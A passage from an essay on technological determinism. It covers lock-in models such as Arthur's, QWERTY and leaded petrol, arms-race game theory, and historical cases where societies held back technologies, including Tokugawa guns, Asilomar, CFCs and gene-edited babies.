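Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, built a general reply on this kind of case in 2015. He accepts that people shape technologies in many ways and for many reasons, and he asks which results survive. Where groups compete hard, through war or trade, those with more effective technology tend to conquer the others or be copied by them. Over time this narrows the range of technologies, even though people make choices at every step. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism. On this account, social groups produce variety and competition reduces it, so Pinch and Bijker can be right about the first process and the determinists about the second. A historian who studies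 one workshop for ten years will find arguments about wheels and skirts, while a study of rival states over three centuries will show that nearly all of them ended up with guns, railways and steel.

Japan's imports of Western technology after 1868 fit this account well. American warships had forced their way into Japanese harbours in the 1850s, and the new government feared what would happen if Japan could not respond in kind.

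Dafoe's version is stronger than Ellul's because it explains why people who prefer a less efficient method lose to competitors who use a more efficient one. But the force then depends on how fierce the competition is. A family that cooks on an old stove faces no such threat, and kitchens, clothes and musical instruments vary a great deal. The force also depends on what the competition rewards, which people can often influence.

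Bicycles show this as well. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke a record for distance covered in an hour that had stood since 1914. He rode a recumbent, a low bicycle on which the rider lies back and meets less wind. The following year the sport's governing body ruled that recumbents did not count as racing bicycles. They might never have taken over the roads, since they are awkward on hills and hard to see in traffic, but the ruling kept them out of official races after they had proved faster on the track.

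The committee could do this because every cyclist who wanted an official record had to accept its rules. Armies have no such committee above them. A mill owner who wants a faster loom banned can appeal to his own parliament, but his rivals abroad don't have to obey it.

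## How separate choices can lock in a technology nobody chose

A mill owner who buys a faster loom to keep up with his rivals knows where the pressure comes from. But people can also end up with a technology that is hard to leave when no rival threatens them and everyone has chosen freely. This can happen even when every buyer knows exactly what he is getting, though Ellul blamed the pursuit of efficiency for such outcomes and Winner blamed poor foresight.

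### Arthur's model

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) models how separate choices can lock in a technology. He begins with an island that gets its first cars all at once and has no rule of the road. At first people drive on either side. Once many more drivers happen to use one side, that side is safer, and soon everybody uses it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and an event as small as a dog running into the road might have decided it.

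In the finished model, published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), users arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Type R users prefer A, type S users prefer B, and each new user is equally likely to be either type. Each technology improves as more people use it, because its makers learn from experience. Users choose whichever is worth more to them when they arrive, and they keep it.

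| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R user | 10 + 0.2 × number already using A | 8 + 0.2 × number already using B |
| Type S user | 8 + 0.2 × number already using A | 10 + 0.2 × number already using B |

The first users follow their own taste. Each R user adds one to A's lead and each S user takes one away, so the lead wanders up and down like the winnings of someone betting on coin tosses. Suppose it reaches 11, with 40 people using A and 29 using B. The next S user would get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 5.8 = 15.8 from B, so she takes A, although she would have chosen B if both had the same number of users. Her choice raises the lead to 12, which gives the next S user a stronger reason to do the same. R users already prefer A, so from then on everyone picks A. An S user switches when 0.2 times A's lead is more than the 2 points by which she prefers B, which means a lead of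 more than 10. If B had got more than 10 ahead, everyone would have picked B.

A lead that wanders at random will eventually cross one of these two lines. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a case of gambler's ruin, in which two players bet until one of them is broke. If S users stick with B when the two technologies are equally good for them, the contest lasts 121 arrivals on average. A and B start with equal chances, but once A is five users ahead, it has a 73 per cent chance of winning.

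Now suppose a government wants to reverse the result. When A leads by 12, the next S user gets 0.4 more from A than from B, so a subsidy just above 0.4 will persuade her to take B. When A leads by 50, the subsidy must be just above 8. Persuading an R user costs 4 more in either case. To bring the lead back to 10, where S users start choosing B without help, the government must persuade two users in a row if A leads by 12 and forty if it leads by 50. If half of them are R users, the subsidies total about 4.6 in the first case and about 244 in the second. The second lead is roughly four times as large but costs more than fifty times as much to undo.

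Arthur therefore thought that ordinary taxes and subsidies would often fail. A small subsidy for the losing technology has no effect, and one large enough to have an effect may drive out the winning technology.

Nobody in this example is deceived or forced. An S user who arrives when 60 people use A and 10 use B gets 20 from A and would get only 12 from B, so she is right to take A. She could still reasonably complain that she had no real choice, because people she never met made B a poor option through their own choices, though none of them decided that everyone should use A.

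The result depends on a technology becoming more attractive as it spreads, and many technologies do not. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Arthur notes that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine also coexisted into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

### When the winner is worse

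A and B in the illustration are equally good overall, so it doesn't much matter which wins. Arthur also gave an example where the choice matters. The first user gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster with use and would be better if enough people used it. The first user chooses A, which makes A better for the second user, and nobody ever adopts B.

According to Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, economists usually assumed that markets pick the best technology, and Arthur argued that this is true only under certain conditions. Two of his critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think markets would fail to pick the best one only under very restrictive conditions. If people expected a large market and knew that B would be better in one, they would all choose B. An owner of B could also pay early users to adopt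 it, then recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 users, the owner of B could afford to spend up to 2,090 on this, and the owner of A only 1,450.

Liebowitz and Margolis also separate three things that people call lock-in. A past choice may be hard to change but harmless, like the side on which a man parts his hair. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or it may be a mistake that people knew they were making and could have avoided. They think that only this last kind counts against markets, and that examples of it are rare.

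Their argument works best when somebody owns the better technology and can see that it is better. No company owns a convention such as driving on the right, and at the start of a new industry hardly anyone knows how good each design will become. People still have to live with a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, even though it may not be the market's fault.

Experiments have given mixed results. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose between competing platforms in a laboratory, sometimes after the worse one had a head start. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), their subjects never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty rounds. Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got the same result. Then they made a seemingly unimportant change, raising some of the payoffs for outcomes in which the players failed to settle on one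 platform, and the result disappeared. So people can escape a bad start, but small details affect whether they do.

Video recorders are an example of a lead that didn't last. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, the electronics company RCA began selling recorders in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that buyers cared more about recording time than about Sony's smaller cassette, although people often cite VHS as an inferior format that won by luck. In the model, a rival can also overcome a lead by improving. With A ahead by 50, a new version of B worth just over 12 points more than the old one would win every newcomer.

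### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. The metal bars that struck the paper jammed if the typist hit certain keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys, which had been in alphabetical order, until the bars jammed less often. Remington began making the machine in 1873.

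QWERTY's early lead was tiny. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival typewriters without Sholes's type bars didn't have his jamming problem, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with a middle row of DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

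David's explanation starts with touch typing, which began in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on Remingtons. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could already use. Each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout a slightly better choice for the next buyer. Retraining typists was also expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

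David also made the stronger claim that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. In a US Navy experiment during the Second World War, retraining typists on it had supposedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. Their later article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes a Navy study in which fourteen typists went from 32 words a minute to 56 after 83 hours on the Dvorak keyboard, a gain of 75 per cent, while eighteen who practised on QWERTY improved by only 28 per cent. But the study measured the two groups differently, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone had cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost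 half. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, the Navy's leading expert in such studies, owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard and by one account had run the experiment himself.

A more careful government test in 1956 went against him. Ten typists practising four hours a day on the new keyboard took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten others who had kept practising on QWERTY. The test involved only twenty typists, and Liebowitz and Margolis were openly defending free markets in a magazine that shares their view. Still, nobody has found a gain close to what David's argument requires. In a 1973 test, typists were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training.

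QWERTY was no accident either. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that Sholes separated the type bars of letters that often occur together, such as T and H. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words long, would use neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Kay had earlier taken similar letter counts as support for David and Arthur, in *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011). The two readings are closer than they look, because a layout that solved a problem well can stay in use after the problem is gone.

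Computers have no type bars, and anyone can change the layout for free, but hardly anyone does. Galbraith and Kay conclude that the gain is too small to be worth the trouble. That is probably true for most people, but they have always typed on QWERTY, so we would expect the same if they were locked in. French keyboards suggest that habit plays some part. A typewriter that Adler sold in France had a QWERTY layout in 1901 and the modern French layout, AZERTY, by 1911, and nobody knows why it changed. It seems unlikely that French typists' hands need A and Q swapped, but the French have used AZERTY ever since.

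Lock-in may matter more in other industries. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which developed them early for submarines and so gave them a large head start in civilian power. He reports that they are considered inferior to other designs. Arthur similarly suspected that steam cars might have turned out better than petrol ones if they had received as much development. But losing technologies don't get that development, so it is very hard to know whether they would have been better.

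### Electric power and momentum

An electricity grid is much harder to replace than a keyboard. Thomas Hughes's history of electric power, *Networks of Power* (1983), covers the early industry in Berlin, Chicago and London, where much the same equipment produced very different systems. Around 1913, London had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies, partly because its local authorities guarded their independence, while a single company supplied most of Chicago. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that social pressures, as well as technical possibilities, shape how the technology develops.

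Hughes took the word "momentum" from physics. A large system has mass, which consists of power stations, cables, trained staff and borrowed money. It has a direction because the people who run it have goals, and a speed because it is growing. From the outside, it can seem to move by itself.

A generator costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is running, so a company that supplies homes in the evening does better if it also supplies factories and trams during the day. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, uses this to explain how grids spread across whole continents. It adds that large companies protect themselves by taking over parts of their surroundings, for example by buying their suppliers and trying to control the unions. Each step makes sense to a manager and gives more people a reason to keep the system going.

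A system can also seem to require new inventions. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how shipbuilders disturbed the magnetic compass when they replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors. Guns were also firing further by then, so a small compass error could make a shell miss by a long way. The American inventor Elmer Sperry saw the problem and used money from an arms race to develop the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect. The shipbuilders who chose iron hulls had helped create the need for it without intending to.

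Sperry often had to start new firms to make his inventions because, according to Hughes, he seldom found a manufacturer willing to give up a product in which it had invested a lot of skill, knowledge and capital. Governments can be reluctant to change too. Unruh (2000) argues in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that industrial economies are stuck with fossil fuels because the energy system and the institutions that govern it grew up together and now support each other. This can hold back cleaner technologies even when they have clear advantages.

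Hughes thought people could alter momentum, though it might take a crisis. In 1926 an Act of Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid with a single frequency of 50 cycles a second. Suppliers in north-east England were using 40 and had to convert, which took several years and public money.

### Leaded petrol and the Collingridge dilemma

In Arthur's model, a government can influence which technology wins at very little cost while neither has much of a lead, but at that stage nobody knows which will turn out better or what harm either might do. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

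Leaded petrol is a good example. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the fuel stopped engines from knocking. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The next year five men died after making the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, which showed that it could kill people who handled it in concentrated form. It was much less clear how small amounts in exhaust fumes would affect everyone else over decades. A government committee examined garage workers and drivers and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban.

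By the time researchers had good evidence that low levels of lead harm children's brains, refineries had been making leaded fuel for half a century and most engines had been designed for it. Drivers wouldn't buy a car that needed unleaded petrol if few stations sold it, and stations wouldn't stock it if few cars needed it. The American government dealt with both sides at once. It required larger stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, just before manufacturers began fitting most new cars with catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins. Even so, leaded petrol remained legal for road vehicles in the United States until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

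Some of the danger was known early. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He had described the dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did. The government could have acted on his warning, but it wanted proof of harm first, which only wide use could supply. So the dilemma is worse where a new product is allowed until someone shows that it is dangerous.

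Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and to prefer technologies that are quick and cheap to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A town unsure how much electricity it will need can build small power stations one at a time and stop when it has enough. If it builds one huge station that takes ten years to finish, it will find out whether it was wrong only after spending all the money.

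### Switching together

Sometimes a whole population would be better off with another technology, yet nobody gains by switching first. Economists call a situation in which no one can do better by changing alone a Nash equilibrium. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that keeping an old technology can be such an equilibrium even when it is worse for people than switching. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) argue that escaping lock-in takes a third force besides the market and the technology itself. A law would be the most obvious choice for that force.

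Sweden's parliament made the switch that the drivers on Arthur's island could not. Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent voted to stay on the left. Parliament decided on the change anyway, and early on Sunday 3 September 1967 traffic throughout the country moved to the right. Workers had to replace hundreds of thousands of road signs, but the police hardly needed to enforce the new rule, since no driver wanted to stay on the left once everyone else had moved.

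### Races

A race is harder to stop because each side gains by breaking an agreement. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build a new class of battleship, with numbers representing what each year is worth to them.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. So A builds regardless of what B does, and B reasons in the same way. Each ends up with 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Each government can truthfully say that the other left it no choice, and someone who saw only the shipyards might think that the number of battleships was growing by itself. People use much the same table to describe rival firms and, more recently, states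 competing over AI.

The answer changes if each country can check what the other is doing. Each can then promise to hold back for as long as the other does. Suppose A breaks the promise, and B finds out after a year and starts building too. Over ten years A gets 4 once and 2 nine times, a total of 22, compared with 30 if it had kept its word. But if B takes six years to find out, A gets 24 in those years and 8 in the other four, a total of 32, so it does better by cheating. With these numbers, A gains by cheating only if B takes more than five years to notice.

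This assumes that B can catch up. If a secret lead of one year would let A win for good, an inspection that comes a year late is useless. The argument also assumes that neither country knows when their rivalry will end, because in the final year neither would have anything to lose by cheating.

Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, suggested in 1912 and 1913 that both countries stop for a year, but Germany wasn't interested. In 1922, five naval powers, including Britain, the United States and Japan, signed a treaty in Washington that largely halted the building of battleships for ten years. They could check on each other easily, since a battleship takes years to build and is almost impossible to hide. But the treaty limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, so the five powers began competing in those.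 Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### What it would take to weaken momentum

Momentum has causes that people can identify, and different causes call for different remedies.

| What keeps the technology going | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| It is worth more because others use it | Letting users of rival products connect to it, or setting one date for everybody to change |
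| Expensive equipment with years of use left | Changing when the equipment wears out, or paying owners to scrap it early |
| Skills that people have learned | Paying for retraining, or designing the replacement to suit the old habits |
| Organisations that live off it | Giving them a share in the replacement, or organising the people who would gain from it |
| Harm that shows up late | Introducing it in stages, measuring the effects from the start and keeping an alternative in production |
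| Fear of a rival | Limits that each side can check quickly enough to respond |

The European Union has tried the first remedy on messaging apps. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest services to let their users exchange messages with people on smaller services that request it. A family could then leave the most popular app and still message the people on it. The US government made it easier for refineries to stop using lead by letting those that cut it quickly sell their unused allowances to slower ones.

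Removing one cause may achieve little if the others remain. A driver in 1970 who had read all the research on lead still had an engine that needed leaded petrol and a filling station that sold only that. Some technologies, probably including QWERTY, aren't worth the effort of replacing.

Somebody also has to be able to apply the remedy. A typist can change her own keyboard, and the Swedish parliament could order every driver to switch sides of the road. No one could give orders to the five naval powers, so they had to agree, and the agreement lasted only until Japan decided it would be better off without it.

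## Technologies that societies refused, slowed or redirected

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that societies can hold back a useful invention for a long time, contrary to the strictest determinists' view that technology follows a set course. She listed inventions that people had left alone or developed slowly although somebody stood to gain from them, including human cloning. AI Impacts has since collected such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for situations in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm other people.

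That definition leaves out people who hold a technology back to protect themselves. Their refusals, which include the best-known example, are still evidence against determinism.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japanese smiths were copying Portuguese matchlocks by 1545, and by the 1590s about 30 per cent of the country's troops carried guns. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese then gave up firearms for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this history's one instance of "successfully turning back the clock". Perrin, in a passage reproduced by the Nippon Foundation, offered it as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's further claim that an economy can stop growing and still support a prosperous, civilized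 life.

Historians of Japan reject the story that the country gave up guns. According to *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018), villagers kept guns throughout the period. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than a thousand guns, while its warriors had 200. Villagers used the guns against the boar and deer that ate their crops. Each village decided whom it could trust with a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because he was selfish. The "sword hunt" of 1588 was mostly about who could wear swords in public.

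The Tokugawa shogunate, the military regime that ruled Japan until 1867, did restrict the making of guns. In 1607 it tried to confine the trade to the town of Nagahama. It later paid the smiths there a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they had no reason to sell to anyone else. Smiths in Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by 1700. The Japanese had known about flintlocks, which fire more reliably than matchlocks, since 1643, but these remained gifts and curiosities. The shogunate thus held back both the manufacture and the improvement of guns. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how the guns already in the country became farm tools for villagers and ceremonial objects for lords.

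Alexander Astroth, quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues that the shogunate ended innovation deliberately and that peace had not made guns irrelevant. The effects of policy and peace are hard to separate, because the shogunate also kept the peace. Its controls could also be evaded. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a Japanese ministry's guide, describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and then set up his own gun works. Enomoto also describes an unwritten understanding between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other, so villagers could protest without starting a small war or being massacred.

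*Guns and Government* (Morillo, 1995) treats Europe and Japan as almost an experiment, since both acquired gunpowder weapons and transformed their armies in the sixteenth century. Afterwards European states kept fighting one another and improving their guns, while Japan had a single government and no foreign wars. Dafoe's argument about competition would predict this difference. By the time American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's weapons had fallen behind. The shogunate could not afford to rearm by itself and had to let the domains do so, and within fifteen years some of them had overthrown it.

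### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. By March 1971 the government had spent $864 million on it, and Boeing was working on two prototypes. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. The House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end the funding. A week later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against an amendment that would have restored $134 million, as the League of Conservation Voters' *SST* (1971) records. President Nixon had lobbied undecided senators until the vote, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. Boeing expected to lay off up to 5,000 people.

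A determinist can fairly reply that Congress gave up very little. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but airlines flew only fourteen of them, and the two governments never recovered their development money. The White House hinted that it would look for private capital to build Boeing's aircraft, but no investor came forward.

The refusal that lasted was a 1973 rule in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, because the shock wave reaches the ground as a boom. The ban closed some of the world's most valuable routes to supersonic aircraft, however much their manufacturers had spent. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts that President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban in June 2025, more than fifty years later. The replacement that the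 agency proposed in July 2026 would limit noise instead of speed. According to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), the boom's pressure at ground level could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about eighteen times as strong.

NASA has built a research aircraft, the X-59, with a long nose that keeps its shock waves from merging into a boom. AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) reports that it has flown at 1.53 times the speed of sound, and that NASA will next measure its noise and then ask people living under its flight path what they heard. If supersonic airliners return to the United States, they will have to be far quieter than the one Congress turned down.

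### The pause on gene splicing

Scientists can also hold back their own work. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from the bacterium *E. coli* to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, pointed out that *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and asked what would happen if tumour genes got into it. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he stopped. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* an antibiotic-resistance gene, which the bacteria went on copying.

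On 26 July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February, along with lawyers and sixteen journalists. The scientists decided, over some loud dissent, that the work should resume under strict rules.

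The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the American rules in July 1976. They required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not need a law to enforce the rules because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. A pause only in America might have sent the work abroad, but *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape the guidelines on both continents.

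At an earlier meeting in 1973, which *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes, Francis Black of Yale warned that the precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, and argued that researchers should accept some risk. The danger turned out to be slight. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that researchers had by then done hundreds of millions of these experiments with no documented harm to public health, and that the authorities had relaxed the rules. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local regulation around Boston even helped the biotechnology industry get started, perhaps because companies then knew which rules applied to them.

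The 1974 halt is poor evidence that people can refuse a technology, because the scientists who called it wanted to continue, and most of them were back at work within two years. Berg doubted that the same method would settle later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells. The researchers themselves had raised the alarm in 1974, and they had agreed on rules before an organised opposition formed. The later disputes involved commercial interests and religious disagreements that no safety rule could resolve.

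### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Around 1928 Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had put lead in petrol, led the development of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. They don't burn and aren't poisonous in small amounts, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

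The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers went on using them in other products. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve production by the end of the century. Within a few years they tightened the agreement, requiring rich countries to stop almost entirely by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

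Several things made it easier to phase out CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had resisted controls but came to support an international limit in 1986 and hoped to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its rich members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories. Makers of asthma inhalers could keep using CFCs until they had a working alternative.

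The main replacements for CFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and after the Chinese authorities acted, emissions fell. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level around 2066. The CFC phase-out is the hardest case for a strict determinist to explain, because CFCs were profitable and in hundreds of millions of homes, yet nobody expects them to come back.

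### Edited babies

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it fairly easy to alter a human embryo. A person who develops from such an embryo can pass the change on to children and grandchildren. At the end of that year the organisers of an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an altered embryo until it was safe and had broad public support. Meanwhile, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. Many other countries had already banned the practice.

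In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, announced that he had edited human embryos anyway and that twin girls had been born from them. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had the virus, but clinics could already stop a father from passing it on by washing his sperm. The edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, so nobody knows whether the girls are protected. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, and none had made them public.

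A Chinese court sent He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to prison for three years, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime. A 2020 survey led by the Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable editing and that none explicitly allowed it. At the end of 2025, no other scientist was known to have created gene-edited babies.

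So far this restraint has done little harm to would-be parents, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Investors may want more than embryo testing can offer. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study heritable editing, saying it would not use the method until research had shown it to be safe. A few months earlier, professional bodies for gene therapy had asked for a ten-year international ban.

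### Weapons the Soviet Union kept making

The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. The Soviet Union was one of its three official sponsors. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation, which employed tens of thousands of people on a secret weapons programme over the next fifteen years. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. Critics later blamed the Asilomar scientists for leaving biological warfare off their agenda.

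The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member who suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The American government believes that Russia still has one, which Russia denies.

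Many Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although Nixon had given up offensive germ weapons in 1969. Without inspections, neither government could have reassured the other. Soviet cheating went unnoticed for about fourteen years, longer than the five needed to make cheating worthwhile in the battleship example.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, view the treaty more favourably. They note that no germ attack by one state on another has been documented in fifty years, and they credit the treaty with keeping people safe, without mentioning the Soviet programme. The treaty may have helped, but generals also had other reasons not to use germs, which are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that releases them.

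### What the successes share

People who study these cases tend to name five conditions that make restraint easier. No case is clear-cut on all five, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| | Few producers | A substitute | Harm people could see | Cheating easy to spot | Little military gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Until 1853 |
| US supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
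| Gene splicing | Fairly few | Safer strains | No | Partly | No |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edited babies | No | For most couples | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| Soviet germ weapons | Yes | Nuclear weapons | Hidden | No | Soviet leaders thought not |

The Soviet Union was a single producer with an alternative weapon, so those two conditions are not enough. It differed from the successful cases mainly because it could hide what it was doing and expected a military advantage from it. Heritable editing is also easy to hide, at least until a child is born, but He Jiankui wanted to be famous for it, so he had to make it public.

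The nuclear test ban of 1963 gives some independent support for the importance of checking compliance. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. They could not agree on inspections to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so they left underground tests out of the ban and continued them. The weapons and governments were the same in both cases, and the ban covered roughly the tests that could be detected from a distance.

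In nearly every success, somebody had power over the people being restrained, which the table omits and which may matter as much. The shogun could punish a gunsmith, Congress could stop paying Boeing, the NIH could withdraw a grant, and a Chinese court could jail He, but nobody had such power over the Soviet Union. The Montreal treaty came closest to succeeding without such an authority, and its members used trade restrictions instead.

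### Hand-picked cases and mere delays

AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing. That is a reasonable way to start a collection, but it can't show how often restraint works. Another collection could emphasize failures, such as the 1899 declaration in which governments promised not to use shells that spread poison gas, before firing millions of them in the First World War. The five conditions have the same weakness, because people drew them from cases they already knew had succeeded or failed.

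How much the selection of cases matters depends on the claim. One good counterexample, such as CFCs, refutes the claim that no useful technology can be held back, however it was chosen. But six chosen cases prove almost nothing about whether restraint usually works or usually fails. The selection may also hide cases of successful restraint, since hardly anyone writes the history of a project that a committee declined to fund.

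Collections like Grace's also include cases of restraint that people should regret. From 1979 until the mid-2000s, an American rule kept material from group A streptococcus out of vaccines, because some children in a small 1960s trial had developed rheumatic fever. The bacterium kills about half a million people a year. The rule is good evidence that a government can hold back something valuable for a generation.

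The other objection is that these societies only postponed what was coming. Barnett and colleagues say this, and they are right about gene splicing. But Japan's delay of two centuries covered the whole lives of seven or eight generations of villagers, and it would have mattered to them. A delay can also change the technology that eventually arrives. Researchers resumed gene splicing with bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory, and airlines may return to supersonic flight with aircraft that hardly anyone on the ground can hear.

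These cases do not refute Barnett and colleagues' narrower prediction about technologies that have no substitute and bring an overwhelming advantage. Refrigerators worked without CFCs, and passengers could still cross America in slower jets. Better guns did bring an overwhelming advantage, but Japan could go without them while it faced no enemy that had them.

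## Whether advanced AI is still a tool

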